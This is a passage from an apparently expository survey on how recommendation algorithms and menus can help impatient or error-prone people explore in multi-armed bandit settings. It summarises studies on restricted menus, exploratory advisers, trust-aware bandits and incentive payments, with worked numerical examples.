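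The app can benefit from offering a worthless road. It would rather test the long shot first, but the impatient driver again avoids the long shot when the other option is a road with an even chance of paying 0.5. If the app instead pairs the long shot with a road that she knows pays nothing, she tries the long shot.

### When the safe arm can stay on the menu

Hiding the familiar options is less useful when people sometimes choose the new one anyway. *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions* (Baek, Dinev and Lykouris, 2026) studies an online shop that has to learn about a new product. Each customer sees a limited number of products and either buys one or leaves. Every product has an attraction, and leaving has an attraction of 1. The probability of each outcome is its attraction divided by the total attraction of leaving and all the products shown. The first customer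 to buy the new product writes a review that reveals its quality to everyone.

Baek and colleagues prove that if every sale earns the same and the shop doesn't discount the future, it should show the new product and fill the rest of the menu with its most attractive known products, even though showing the new product alone would get the review soonest.

Suppose the new product has an attraction of 0.5 and a known one has an attraction of 2. If the shop shows only the new product, a third of customers buy it, so the first sale takes three customers on average, two of whom leave without buying. If it shows both, one customer in seven buys the new product, so its first sale takes seven customers on average. Two of those seven leave without buying and four buy the known product. The shop loses two customers either way, but it makes four extra sales when it shows both. A shop that showed the new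 product alone and sold it to the third customer would have to sell to all of the next four to match that total.

The impatient driver is different because she chooses without error, so she would never try an unknown road shown beside the safe one. Even if she did so occasionally, the app would gain nothing by waiting, because delay doesn't reduce the loss from the trial.

A shop with several new products also has to decide how many to show at once. The best number rises with their chance of beating the known products, and it doesn't depend on how attractive they look before anyone has bought one. For example, a menu might have four places, with known products whose attractions range from 5 to 9 and four new products that each have a 10% chance of an attraction of 10 and otherwise have 5. The best menu then contains two new products. Baek and colleagues show that UCB tends to include too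 many new products and Thompson sampling too few, and that the regret of either can be arbitrarily larger than the best policy's.

### Menus for a person who makes mistakes

A menu can also protect a person from her own errors. Bengs and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Preselection Bandits under the Plackett-Luce Model*, consider someone whose tastes are fixed but who doesn't always pick the arm she likes best. Each arm i has a score vᵢ, and the best arm's score is 1. Under the Plackett-Luce model, she picks arm i from a menu S with probability

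vᵢ / Σ vⱼ, summed over all arms j in S.

The algorithm starts without knowing the scores, and it sees which arm she picks but no reward. The value of a menu is the average score of the arm she picks from it:

R(S) = Σ vᵢ² / Σ vᵢ, with both sums over the arms in S.

Regret is the sum over rounds of R(S\*) − R(Sₜ), where S\* is the best possible menu and Sₜ is the menu shown in round t.

If the algorithm can choose the size of the menu, the best menu contains only the best arm. If the size is fixed, the best menu always includes the best arm, but it may fill the other places with the worst arms instead of the runners-up. Suppose five arms have scores of 1, 0.122, 0.044, 0.037 and 0.017, and the menu has three places. The top three arms give an average score of 0.87, while the best arm and the two worst give 0.95, because the person is less likely to pick the wrong one. When the scores are 1,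 0.681, 0.572, 0.543 and 0.399, the top three arms make the best menu, because a wrong pick lowers the score less and she would pick even the worst arm fairly often.

UCB does badly with fixed menus because its optimism tends to exclude weak arms that belong on the menu. Bengs and Hüllermeier instead draw a random value from the confidence range of each arm's score, measured relative to a leading arm, and show the menu that looks best on those values. Some draws are pessimistic, so weak arms can appear. With n arms and T rounds, the method's worst-case regret is at most of order √(nT log T). Bengs and Hüllermeier also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(nT) when the menu holds at most a quarter of the arms.

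For menus of any size, the corresponding lower bound is of order √T. The second algorithm starts with large menus and drops arms once the person's choices show that she prefers the leading arm. For fixed scores, its regret grows only with log T, but the bound also includes 1/(1 − vᵢ)² for each inferior arm, so the bound is weak when an inferior arm is almost as good as the best one.

These guarantees assume that her choices reveal which arm is best for her. An impatient driver who always takes the safe road would appear to score it highest. An algorithm that could choose the size of the menu would eventually show her only that road, and neither she nor the algorithm would learn whether another road was better.

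### When two imperfect rankings beat one

In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue and colleagues assume that the algorithm and the person both make errors. Each ranks all the items, and the person picks her highest-ranked item from the algorithm's top k. In their main model, the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−φd), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy.

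They prove that when the algorithm offers two items and the person chooses between them, they are more likely to pick the best item together than either is alone, provided that the algorithm and the person are equally accurate and make independent errors. With three roads and φ = 1, for example, each alone picks the best road 66.5% of the time, and together they pick it 69.3% of the time.

The person corrects the algorithm's mistake in 18.6% of cases and overrules its correct first choice in 15.9%. When the menu contains the two best roads, these effects cancel exactly. The whole gain comes from menus that pair the best road with the worst, because she can tell those two apart more easily.

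The person's accuracy matters more than the algorithm's, because an algorithm that already includes the best road almost every time can do little to improve the menu. Suppose one has φ = 1.3 and the other φ = 1. If the person is more accurate, together they pick the best road about 74% of the time, slightly more often than she would alone. If the algorithm is more accurate, they pick it 71% of the time, less often than the algorithm would alone.

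The benefit also depends on her forming her own view. If she anchors on the algorithm's ranking, treating it as the truth and adding her own errors to it, the joint result is worse than the algorithm's alone at every menu size. In the example with equal accuracy, the success rate drops from 69.3% to 55%. In simulations with weaker anchoring, working together still helped if the menu was small enough. An app could reduce anchoring by showing its routes in no particular order.

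### When a misaligned algorithm gives better menus

An algorithm can help a person choose better by leaving out an option she might confuse with the best one. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, give the example of a driver who confuses the best of three routes with the second best 10% of the time. Alone she picks the best route 90% of the time, but if the app shows only the best and the worst, she always picks the best. An algorithm could show this pair more often by ranking the worst route second. They call such an algorithm misaligned, meaning that its underlying ranking differs from the person's.

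In the example with φ = 1, an algorithm that ranks the worst road second and is just as noisy as before raises the joint success rate from 69.3% to 74.0%. A noise-free algorithm that always showed the best and the worst road would raise it to 84.4%.

Song and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose two algorithms are identical except that the second swaps two items in its ranking. The person does better with the second algorithm if both items have the lowest value to her, and worse if one of them is her top item. When only the top item has any value, the best ranking for the algorithm puts it first and all the others in reverse order.

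Removing the second-best item has a downside, because that item usually has some value too. Suppose a noise-free app always includes the best road and must choose one other road to show a driver with φ = 1. If the best road is worth 1 and the worst 0, showing the worst one is better only when the second best is worth less than about 0.42. More generally, Song and colleagues find that misalignment helps when one item is far more valuable than the swapped ones and the person is reasonably accurate, and that it hurts when the swapped items are both near the top or the person is very error-prone.

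The app that hides the safe road is misaligned in the harmful way because it removes the option that is best by the impatient driver's weights. In Song and colleagues' example, the app leaves her best option available and removes one that is nearly as good.

One algorithm often has to serve people with different tastes. Song and colleagues show that a noise-free algorithm always achieves the highest average benefit, but it may leave a minority worse off than if its members chose alone. Occasionally varying the menu can help this minority, because people who like an added item often pick it and others usually ignore it. In one set of simulations, requiring that everyone benefit lowered the highest average value from 0.989 to as little as 0.954.

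Another test used menus of three kinds of sushi out of five, with real preference rankings and simulated errors. Once people were accurate enough, making them more accurate reduced the share who benefited from any single algorithm. Someone who already chooses well has less to gain from a shorter menu but still risks losing a favourite.

### When the person is still learning her own tastes

In Bengs and Hüllermeier's model, the person's preferences are fixed, so the algorithm learns them more accurately as she makes more choices. The choices of someone who is still learning about the arms can mislead the algorithm, because she may have given up on a good arm after an unlucky first try.

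In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), the algorithm offers one arm at a time and the person accepts or rejects it. Only she sees the rewards. She keeps a confidence interval for each arm and rejects an arm only when its whole interval lies below another arm's. If her intervals have a standard width, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/δ recommendations to find the best arm with an error probability of at most δ. With access to the rewards, it would need only about log(1/δ).

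The difference arises because the algorithm has to wait for her judgement to become reliable. In the first phase, it builds up her experience by offering each arm repeatedly until she rejects it, then starting again. It treats a rejection as proof that an arm is inferior only in the second phase. With three arms and standard intervals, the first phase takes about 120 accepted offers for a 5% error probability and 600 for 1%. If the algorithm could see the rewards, going from 5% to 1% would require only about 50% more data.

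*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to menus of two items, each described by d features. The person's estimate of an item improves as she tries similar ones, and she may raise or lower that estimate when she is uncertain about it. The algorithm keeps track of the set of tastes she might have. Each menu divides this set in two, and once her choice is reliable enough, the algorithm discards the part that conflicts with it.

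The algorithm's regret is of order d²T^(1/2 + ρ), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ρ measures how slowly the person's learning converges and how strongly uncertainty affects her choices. If she learns efficiently, ρ is close to 0 and regret grows roughly as √T. As ρ approaches 1/2, regret becomes proportional to T, so the algorithm can't learn her tastes if she never learns them herself.

The menus themselves can also change a person's tastes. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024), how much a person likes each item depends on what she has chosen before, so today's menu affects tomorrow's choices. The algorithm can't be expected to match the reward of the best single item. If she likes all items equally and the menu always has three, she picks any given item in at most a third of the rounds on average. Agarwal and Brown therefore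 compare the algorithm with patterns of choice that its menus could produce.

### A test with a wildfire game

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested menus on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and the player tries to save as many as possible. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random from the other burning tiles to their neighbours. A tile burns for three steps unless the player puts it out.

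An AI trained on the game rates every burning tile, and a rule turns its ratings into a menu. The rule rescales the ratings so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst 0, then gives every tile except the best a small random boost. The player may choose any tile whose score is then within ε of the best tile's. The menu contains every burning tile at ε = 1 and usually only the AI's first choice when ε is near 0.

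Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0. Ignoring the boosts, the menu contains the first two tiles when ε = 0.1 and the first three when ε = 0.4. For a given ε, the player has more options when the AI scores several tiles close to the best one, and fewer when one tile scores well above the rest.

The random boosts make the average result change smoothly with ε, so nearby values of ε perform similarly. Straitouri and colleagues used this to find the best ε with a bandit algorithm whose arms are the possible values of ε. The algorithm tests the midpoint of each interval, drops intervals with poor results and divides the rest in half. In simulations based on the players' results, it needed fewer games to find good values than a method that tested evenly spaced values equally often.

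At the best ε, players with menus scored 29.65% better than people playing alone, meaning that roughly 30% fewer tiles caught fire. They scored 2.31% better than the AI alone. The AI alone therefore did about 28% better than people alone, so most of the improvement came from following the AI closely, although the players' judgement added something. The best results came from ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. The researchers seem to have chosen this range using the same games, which could slightly exaggerate the advantage over the AI.

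The experiment shows that limited menus can help real people make decisions whose effects build up over time, at least in one simple game. It doesn't show that menus can overcome impatience. The players and the AI had the same goal, and the AI had finished learning before the study began, so nobody had to give up reward to test an unknown option. A menu might help someone who reacts to the nearest fire without considering where it will spread, but the study did not test whether that was why people did worse than the AI.

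### Discounting in models with menus

Several of these models include short-sightedness or discounting without making it the source of disagreement between the algorithm and the person. The 2022 model by Yao and colleagues allows a purely myopic person, but as one of many types whose tastes the algorithm must be able to learn. Agarwal and Brown's discount factor describes how quickly a person's past choices lose their influence on her tastes, not how she values future rewards. Straitouri and colleagues apply the same discount factor, 0.99, to the results of the players and the AI. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025), the algorithm discounts future losses, but it limits the information a person uses to make a prediction, not the arms she can pull.

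Only the driving-app paper by Donahue and colleagues studies a person who chooses from a menu of arms and may be more or less myopic than the algorithm.

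## Does advice from a more exploratory algorithm help?

An app that shows every road and merely recommends one can do little to help an impatient driver who already knows the odds, because she can still take the safe road. Advice can help more when someone repeats choices from habit, chooses erratically or misjudges the odds, as many people did in the laboratory bandit experiments.

### Four advisers, from greedy to highly exploratory

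Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, asked 52 people online to play a game with six slot machines and 30 pulls. Each machine paid between 0 and 4 points, with its own fixed probabilities. Everyone played without help and with each of four advising algorithms, in varying order. In the advised games, players first named the machine they wanted, then saw the algorithm's suggestion and made a final choice.

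Two of the advisers were ε-greedy: 0.1-greedy suggested a random arm 10% of the time and 0.9-greedy 90% of the time. The third was UCB. The fourth, horizon-aware UCB, reduces UCB's exploration bonus as the game goes on. Its score for arm a on pull n is

score(a) = average reward of a + w · √(2 ln n / n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of earlier pulls of the arm. The weight w falls in a straight line from 1 on the first pull to 0 on the last, so the algorithm begins as UCB and ends as a greedy chooser.

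Suppose one arm has averaged 2.6 points over six pulls and another has averaged 2.3 over two. On pull 15, horizon-aware UCB scores them 3.09 and 3.15, so it suggests the second. If the records are still the same on pull 25, the scores are 2.78 and 2.61, so it suggests the first. Ordinary UCB suggests the second arm both times, although by pull 25 the player has little time left to use what they would learn from it.

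Playing alone, horizon-aware UCB had an average regret of 22 points, UCB and the unassisted players both had 23, 0.1-greedy had 36, and 0.9-greedy had 40. If how well an algorithm plays alone determined how much its advice helps, UCB and horizon-aware UCB should have been about equally helpful.

Only players advised by horizon-aware UCB did better than people playing alone, and they also did better than the algorithm did by itself. Their regret was about 6 points lower than that of players advised by UCB, even though the two algorithms differ by only 1 point when they play alone. Players advised by 0.1-greedy did about as well as those advised by UCB, or slightly better, although 0.1-greedy does 13 points worse than UCB when each plays alone. Players did worst with 0.9-greedy. Pandya and colleagues call the 6-point difference significant, but the pairwise tests they describe all compare other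 algorithms with 0.9-greedy.

The most useful adviser explored early and then stopped in time, so more exploration did not make for better advice. Pandya and colleagues suggest that this adviser got people to try arms they would otherwise have ignored, while the people had a better idea of what a good arm looks like than an algorithm with no prior knowledge.

### Advice that works later

When the suggestion differed from their first choice, players switched to it only about 4% of the time, or roughly once a game. This rate was similar for all four advisers. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the advice worked indirectly, by changing which arms people chose on later pulls.

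To test this, they counted how many pulls passed before a player chose an arm that the adviser had suggested. For comparison, they worked out what each adviser would have suggested during the unassisted games. People took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose an arm that horizon-aware UCB would have suggested when they played without help, and fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. For 0.1-greedy, the delay was about 2.5 pulls with or without help, so its advice seems to have changed little.

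The low switching rate may be partly due to the procedure, since people who have just named a choice may be reluctant to abandon it. A single switch can also matter more than Pandya and colleagues allow. If a driver in the two-arm example accepted only 4% of recommendations to explore, she would first try the unknown road in round 25 on average. Her expected regret over 1,000 rounds would be about 2, compared with 70 if she never tried it. Similarly, one well-timed switch to an untried slot machine could reveal the best one.

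### Did people do best with an adviser like themselves?

Pandya and colleagues also measured how evenly each person spread their choices when playing alone. They used entropy, which is 0 for someone who always picks the same arm and 2.58 for someone who picks all six equally often. They then sorted the participants by hand into two groups. The 21 people in Group 1 tried nearly every arm and then settled on one or two, much as horizon-aware UCB does. The 31 people in Group 2 kept spreading their choices until the end.

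In Group 1, 57% of people got their best score with horizon-aware UCB and 7% with 0.1-greedy. In Group 2, 16% did best with horizon-aware UCB and 39% with 0.1-greedy. Group 1 reduced its regret to 16 with horizon-aware UCB, but did worse with 0.1-greedy than it had alone. Group 2 also trusted 0.1-greedy more, rating it 4.5 on average, compared with 3.4 in Group 1. Pandya and colleagues conclude that people perform better with an adviser whose strategy resembles their own.

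The evidence for Group 2 is weak. The 39% is 12 of 31 people, and if all four advisers were equally good for this group, at least that many would still do best with 0.1-greedy about 6.5% of the time. Group 2's average regret was also about the same with 0.1-greedy as with horizon-aware UCB. Those who did better with 0.1-greedy gained 13 points on average, while those who did better with horizon-aware UCB gained 19.

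It is also doubtful that Group 2 resembled 0.1-greedy. Its entropy levelled off at 2.4, close to the roughly 2.46 that 30 completely random choices among six arms would give. The entropy curve for 0.1-greedy has a similar shape, but that algorithm picks the leading arm at least nine times in ten. If people in Group 2 were choosing almost at random, an adviser that kept recommending the leading arm may have helped them because it behaved differently from them.

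### Three advisers of almost equal quality

In the experiment by Pandya and colleagues, the advisers differed in quality as well as in how much they explored. Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) separated quality from exploration in a larger online experiment. The details below come from an earlier working paper by Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, which analyses data from 587 participants. Each participant played three games alone and then three more, either alone again or with one of three advisers. Each game had ten arms and 70 pulls. The arms' mean rewards varied around 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and individual rewards varied around those means with the same standard deviation.

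All three advisers used the same learning rule. They scored each arm as

score(a) = m(a) + b · s(a),

where m(a) is the current estimate of the arm's mean and s(a) is the uncertainty of that estimate, and recommended the arm with the highest score. Only the exploration weight b differed. It was 0.4 for the exploitative adviser, 1.4 for the balanced one and 3.3 for the exploratory one.

Suppose a player has pulled one arm eight times and its estimated mean is 62, with an uncertainty of 3.3. An untried arm has an estimated mean of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. The exploitative adviser scores the two arms 63 and 54, and the balanced adviser scores them 67 and 64, so both recommend the familiar arm. The exploratory adviser scores them 73 and 83, so it recommends the untried arm, which is expected to yield 12 fewer points on that pull.

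Bao and colleagues chose the weights so that the exploitative and exploratory advisers would earn the same when playing alone. The table gives averages per game, except for the points, which are averages per pull:

| Adviser | Points when the algorithm plays alone | Choices that matched the advice, out of 70 | Switches between arms | Points earned by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.3 | 58.9 |
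| Exploitative | 61 | 57.2 | 14.6 | 60.4 |
| Balanced | 62 | 54.2 | 16.7 | 60.8 |
| Exploratory | 61 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 60.0 |

The exploitative and balanced advisers clearly raised earnings. The exploratory adviser's gain of 1.1 points over playing alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but neither were the differences among the three advisers. Danwitz and colleagues conclude that people benefited from the exploratory advice even though they were reluctant to follow it. With every adviser, participants earned slightly less than the algorithm does alone, so this experiment did not reproduce the finding that a person and an algorithm together can do better than either alone.

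A participant may match the exploitative adviser only because she would have picked the same arm anyway. Bao and colleagues therefore used the unassisted games to estimate how erratic each person's choices were, then estimated how many points a recommendation seemed to add to an arm's appeal for that person. By this measure too, people followed the exploitative adviser most. Participants also rated the exploratory adviser less helpful than the exploitative one (0.45 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1).

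People were no more willing to follow an adviser when it explored about as much as they did. They mostly followed advisers that explored less than they did. The people who had explored most when working alone gained the most from advice. People who switched often also tended to earn less, so they had more room to improve.

These results are evidence against matching, but they provide little evidence about patience. The participants explored mostly at random, and few of them favoured uncertain arms in order to learn, whereas an adviser with a high b does. A careless person and an exploratory algorithm may switch arms equally often for different reasons, so comparing how variable their choices were could not show whether they valued later rewards equally.

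Danwitz and colleagues suggest that people may take consistent advice as a sign of competence. The experiment didn't test this, and other explanations are possible. Following exploratory advice means giving up immediate reward, which someone cautious or impatient may refuse to do. It also means leaving the arm they have just used, and people in these games often repeat their last choice.

### When people ignore advice or follow only half of it

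Refusing exploratory advice can make the next recommendation look even stranger. If the player in the example above stays with her familiar arm until she has pulled it 35 times, and its estimate remains at 62, the exploratory adviser's score for it falls from 73 to about 67.5, while the untried arm still scores 83. The adviser therefore keeps recommending arms she doesn't want. Bao and colleagues found that ignored advisers appeared more exploratory than they would have if people had followed them. This loop doesn't fully explain why people resist exploratory recommendations, because Danwitz and colleagues report that people were reluctant to follow them whether or not they had ignored them before.

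Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits*, analyse what happens if unwelcome recommendations also reduce trust. In their model, a person has a set of arms that she finds credible. She follows a recommendation with probability

trust = (1 + earlier recommendations from her set) / (2 + all earlier recommendations),

and otherwise makes her own choice. If she finds two of ten arms credible and the adviser recommends each arm five times, her trust falls from 0.5 to 0.21.

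UCB can fail badly with such a person. She rarely pulls the arms it recommends for exploration, so their exploration bonuses stay high. UCB then keeps recommending them, and she trusts it even less. Cai and Zhang construct a case in which UCB's regret over T rounds is at least of order T/√(log T), which is almost proportional to T. Their own algorithm first recommends each arm many times, uses her responses to identify the credible ones, and then runs UCB on those arms alone. With K arms, its regret is at most of order √(KT log T) + K⁴ log² T, which is close to the best possible when T is large enough.

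With two arms, the first stage as Cai and Zhang specify it takes about 8,800 of 10,000 rounds. The guarantee also requires a best arm to be among those she already finds credible. If a driver distrusts every unfamiliar road and the best road is new to her, this condition fails, and the algorithm would learn never to recommend that road. Her trust also doesn't respond to results in this model, so a good trip on a road she distrusted would not change her mind.

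*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows with a small example that partly followed advice can be worse than none. In driving terms, suppose a driver's usual route is worth 0.50 and the app's route 0.55, but the app's route passes a junction where her habitual turn leads to a lasting loss. If she follows each recommendation with probability one half, she sometimes takes the app's route and then makes the wrong turn, so her expected value falls to 0.275. She would do better than her usual route only if she followed more than 95% of recommendations. If the habitual turn instead leads somewhere better than either route's destination, following each recommendation with probability one half is worth 0.775, more than always taking either route.

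Advice to explore often has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the safe arm gives a reward of 0.7, and the noisy arm was worth trying only if a first success led to a second pull. Someone who accepts the first recommendation and then returns to the safe arm loses 0.2 on average and gains nothing. An adviser that expects her to switch back after one pull shouldn't recommend the noisy arm at all.

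### What is achievable when each side knows something different

A driver might also ignore advice for a good reason, such as roadworks that she can see but that aren't in the app's data. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, study how well a human and a machine with different information can learn to work together. In each round, the machine receives some information and sends a recommendation. The human sees the recommendation and some information of her own, then chooses an action. Both observe the reward, and their shared objective is to maximise it.

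The machine has N₁ possible rules for turning its information into recommendations, and the human has N₂ rules for turning recommendations and her own information into one of K actions. Regret compares their results with those of the best pair of rules. If they shared all their information and knew each other's rules, they could keep expected regret over T rounds to

√(2TK ln(N₁N₂)).

The number of rules appears only inside a logarithm, so having many rules does little harm. One result can show how each of many rules would have performed.

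That advantage disappears if either side has private information or doesn't know the other's rules. Suppose an app can recommend the road it expects to be faster or the one it expects to be slower. Recommending the faster road is better if the driver follows the recommendation, and recommending the slower one is better if she does the opposite. An app that doesn't know how she responds has to try both. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that regret can then be at least of order √(TN₁), even with only two actions and a human who has nothing to learn.

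A simple arrangement comes close to this limit. The human tells the machine which of its rules to use, compares the results, and gradually favours the combinations that work. This keeps regret to at most

√(2TKN₁ ln(N₁N₂)).

With 10,000 rounds, two actions and 100 rules on each side, the guarantee is about 6,070, compared with 607 if the two sides shared everything. If the machine has only four rules, such as four advisers that explore to different degrees, the guarantee improves to about 980. So an app could test a few styles of advice on a driver who uses it often enough, but it couldn't search through hundreds.

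Learning is also much easier if the machine's best rule doesn't depend on the human's. Bordt and von Luxburg call this policy space independence. A fixed division of labour achieves it, for example if the app decides all motorway trips and the driver decides all local ones. With two possible recommendations and the other numbers as before, the guarantee is about 860, even with 100 rules on each side.

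The model gives a best case for real people because it assumes two fully rational players. Bordt and von Luxburg acknowledge that a person could not carry out the calculations. The players also share a goal, so the results show how hard it is for them to coordinate even when they are equally patient.

### Should an adviser match the person's patience or correct it?

An adviser has good reason to correct mistakes. The people who explored most in Bao and colleagues' experiment gained most from advice, and people in Group 2 of Pandya and colleagues' experiment may have benefited from an adviser much greedier than they were. Both experiments paid people according to their total or average points, so players who explored too much or too little were failing at their own goal.

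Impatience, by contrast, isn't a mistake by the person's own standards. If the app is meant to help her on her own terms, it should match her patience and still correct her errors. Suppose a driver has γ = 0.5, which gives the unknown road an index of 0.18. If the safe road gives a reward of 0.15, the app should recommend the unknown road, even if she usually takes the safe one out of habit. If the safe road gives 0.3, the app should leave her on the safe road, although an app with γ = 0.9 would recommend exploring.

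An app that matches a naive present-biased driver's long-run patience can still give her useful information. A reminder that she has put off trying the unknown road every day for a month could show her that she is choosing between trying it now and never trying it.

No experiment has yet tested this approach. A test would require measuring each person's patience separately, giving people rewards they enjoy as they arrive, and varying the adviser's patience without changing the quality of its information. The wording of the advice could matter too. Participants in both experiments saw only a highlighted option, and an explanation such as "this road is untested, but a good result would help you all month" might make an exploratory recommendation look less like an error. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) proposes experiments on how the wording of advice passes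 an algorithm's biases on to people.

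## How can payments or withheld information lead short-sighted people to explore?

An impatient driver who knows the odds has no reason to follow an app's advice to explore. The app can give her a reason by paying for the trip, or by using information she lacks so that its recommendation changes what she expects from the road.

### What one exploratory trip costs

In the two-arm example, the safe road gives 0.3 and the unknown road gives an expected 0.1, so a fully myopic driver will try the unknown road for a payment of 0.2. A driver with γ = 0.5 needs only 0.13, because what she learns will help her on later trips and she values that help at 0.07. Drivers with γ of about 0.74 or higher need no payment.

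The trial is worth 0.43 to an app with γ = 0.9. If money and reward count equally, the app is left with 0.23 after paying the myopic driver, or 0.30 after paying the other one. The app pays only once because a single trip reveals which road is better, and the driver then takes that road without payment.

When an arm is noisy, the payment needed to get someone to try it changes after every result. In the earlier example, where the safe arm gives 0.7 and the noisy arm is expected to give 0.5, a myopic driver needs a payment of 0.2 for the first trip. The second trip requires 0.03 if the first succeeded and 0.37 if it failed.

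### How much reward payments can guarantee

Frazier and colleagues, in *Incentivizing exploration*, study a principal with discount factor γ that faces a stream of fully myopic people. Let OPT be the most that the principal could expect to earn, after discounting, if it pulled the arms itself. With expected discounted payments of at most b · OPT, it can guarantee a reward of at least ρ · OPT on every bandit if

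√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ.

Han and colleagues prove a more general bound that reduces to this one when everyone values money equally, and they show that no policy can beat it in the worst case. For γ = 0.9, the condition gives these prices:

| Guaranteed share of the optimum | Payments, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 100% | Up to 90% |

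Most bandits require smaller payments. In the two-arm example, a payment of 0.2, about 6% of the optimum of 3.43, is enough to achieve the whole optimum instead of half.

The worst cases are again Diamonds in the Rough, which have an endless supply of unknown arms. Suppose the safe arm gives 0.1 per pull and an unknown arm gives an expected 0.09. If valuable arms are extremely rare but give correspondingly large rewards, searching for one is worth 9 to the principal, while the safe arm is worth 1. Without payments, myopic people would always choose the safe arm, leaving the principal with a ninth of the optimum. Covering the 0.01 difference on each exploratory pull would cost the principal 0.1 over the whole search, about 1% of the optimum.

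Now suppose an unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.011. Searching is worth 1.1, barely more than the safe arm, and the payments add up to 0.89. Payments are therefore cheapest when the principal would lose the most from people refusing to explore. The high cost in the table's last row applies to bandits in which the principal would lose almost nothing by letting people stay on the safe arm.

### Mixing paid and unpaid pulls

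The theorem relies on time-expanded policies. In each round, the principal lets the person choose freely with probability p. Otherwise, it pays her to pull the arm that a chosen long-run policy would pull next. If the best-looking arm has an expected reward of x and the policy's arm has one of y, the payment is x − y.

Let λ be the weight of a unit of payment compared with a unit of reward. The round's expected reward minus its weighted payment is

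px + (1 − p)(y − λ(x − y)) = y + (x − y)(p − λ(1 − p)).

If p = λ/(1 + λ), the last term disappears and the round is worth exactly y, because the extra reward from unpaid pulls offsets the weighted payments for the others. In the two-arm example, λ = 0.5 gives p = 1/3. A third of the rounds are then unpaid and give 0.3. The rest are worth zero, since they give 0.1 minus a weighted payment of 0.1. The average is 0.1, the same as the unknown arm's expected reward.

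The principal still loses time. Its policy advances only in paid rounds, so with p = 1/3 the policy takes half as long again to carry out. This delay has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to

η = (1 − p)γ/(1 − pγ),

which is 0.86 when γ = 0.9. The theorem comparing two discount factors then limits the damage. After subtracting weighted payments, the principal keeps at least 1 − pγ of the optimum, or 70% here. For the proof to work, the policy advances according to the number of paid pulls and ignores some of what people reveal on unpaid ones. An app that used all the results could do better.

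The principal also has to see which arm the person pulled. Han and colleagues show that if the principal sees only the reward, it cannot get people to pull the optimal arms. A funding agency has this problem when it can't tell whether a scientist got a result from an ambitious project or came across it by luck.

### When money matters more to some people

Han and colleagues extend the model to people who value money differently. A payment of c is worth r · c to a person with conversion ratio r. A student with r = 2 would try the unknown road for 0.1, while a wealthy driver with r = 0.5 would want 0.4.

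Suppose half the drivers are students and half are wealthy, all are fully myopic, and the app can't tell them apart. Paying the first driver 0.4 leaves the app with a net gain of 0.03. Offering each driver 0.1 until a student accepts is worth 0.30, even though it delays the trial by one round on average.

If the principal knows each person's ratio, the best time-expanded policy pays only people whose ratio is above a threshold, so exploratory trips go to the people who most need the money. Better information about the ratios never lowers the guarantee.

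### Paying people who are learning too

People who want to learn for their own benefit may explore without being paid. *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a company that wants to find the product with the highest average value across a group of people. Each person has her own tastes and tries to earn as much reward as possible over the whole run.

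To do well in the long run, such a person must keep checking the arms that look worse. If an arm's mean is μ and her best arm's mean is μₘₐₓ, a classic result puts the number of checks over T rounds at no less than about

ln T / KL(μ, μₘₐₓ),

where KL is a measure of how hard it is to tell the two reward distributions apart. For two roads with success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives about 80 trips on the worse road in 1,000, although the result is exact only for very long runs.

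The company therefore pays nothing for the first half of the run and only watches. In the second half, it pays for the information that is still missing. Its estimate for each arm combines everyone's results, so each person has to contribute less as the number of people, M, grows, and with enough people the company pays almost nothing for exploration.

This free exploration depends on the driver's patience. A driver with γ = 0.5 isn't trying to keep long-run regret low, and she may abandon a road for good after a few bad trips.

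Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, consider one person who stays for the whole run. She pulls the arm with the highest sum of her own average reward so far and the payment on offer. The principal sees which arm she pulls and its own earnings from the pull, but not her rewards or averages. If her averages are 0.6 for one arm and 0.45 for another, any payment above 0.15 on the second arm will make her switch to it, but the principal has to discover this by testing offers. Each pull can also change her averages, and therefore the payment needed.

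Over T rounds with K arms, Liu and Ratliff's algorithm keeps the principal's regret, relative to always making the best possible offer, to order √(KT log T). It occasionally returns to inferior arms because the results make later price searches easier. If the person also explores at random with a probability that shrinks over time, the bound grows as T^(2/3). The best earlier bound for such random exploration grew as T^(11/12) and assumed that the person already knew her true mean rewards. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are about 460 and 4,600.

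### Why a recommendation can be worth following

When many people use an app, the app collects more information than any one of them has. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) explains how to use this advantage to get myopic people to explore without paying them. In its model, each person makes one choice and leaves. She knows the odds, the app's rule and her place in the queue, but she sees only her own recommendation. The rule is incentive-compatible if following the recommendation is always in her interest, given what she knows.

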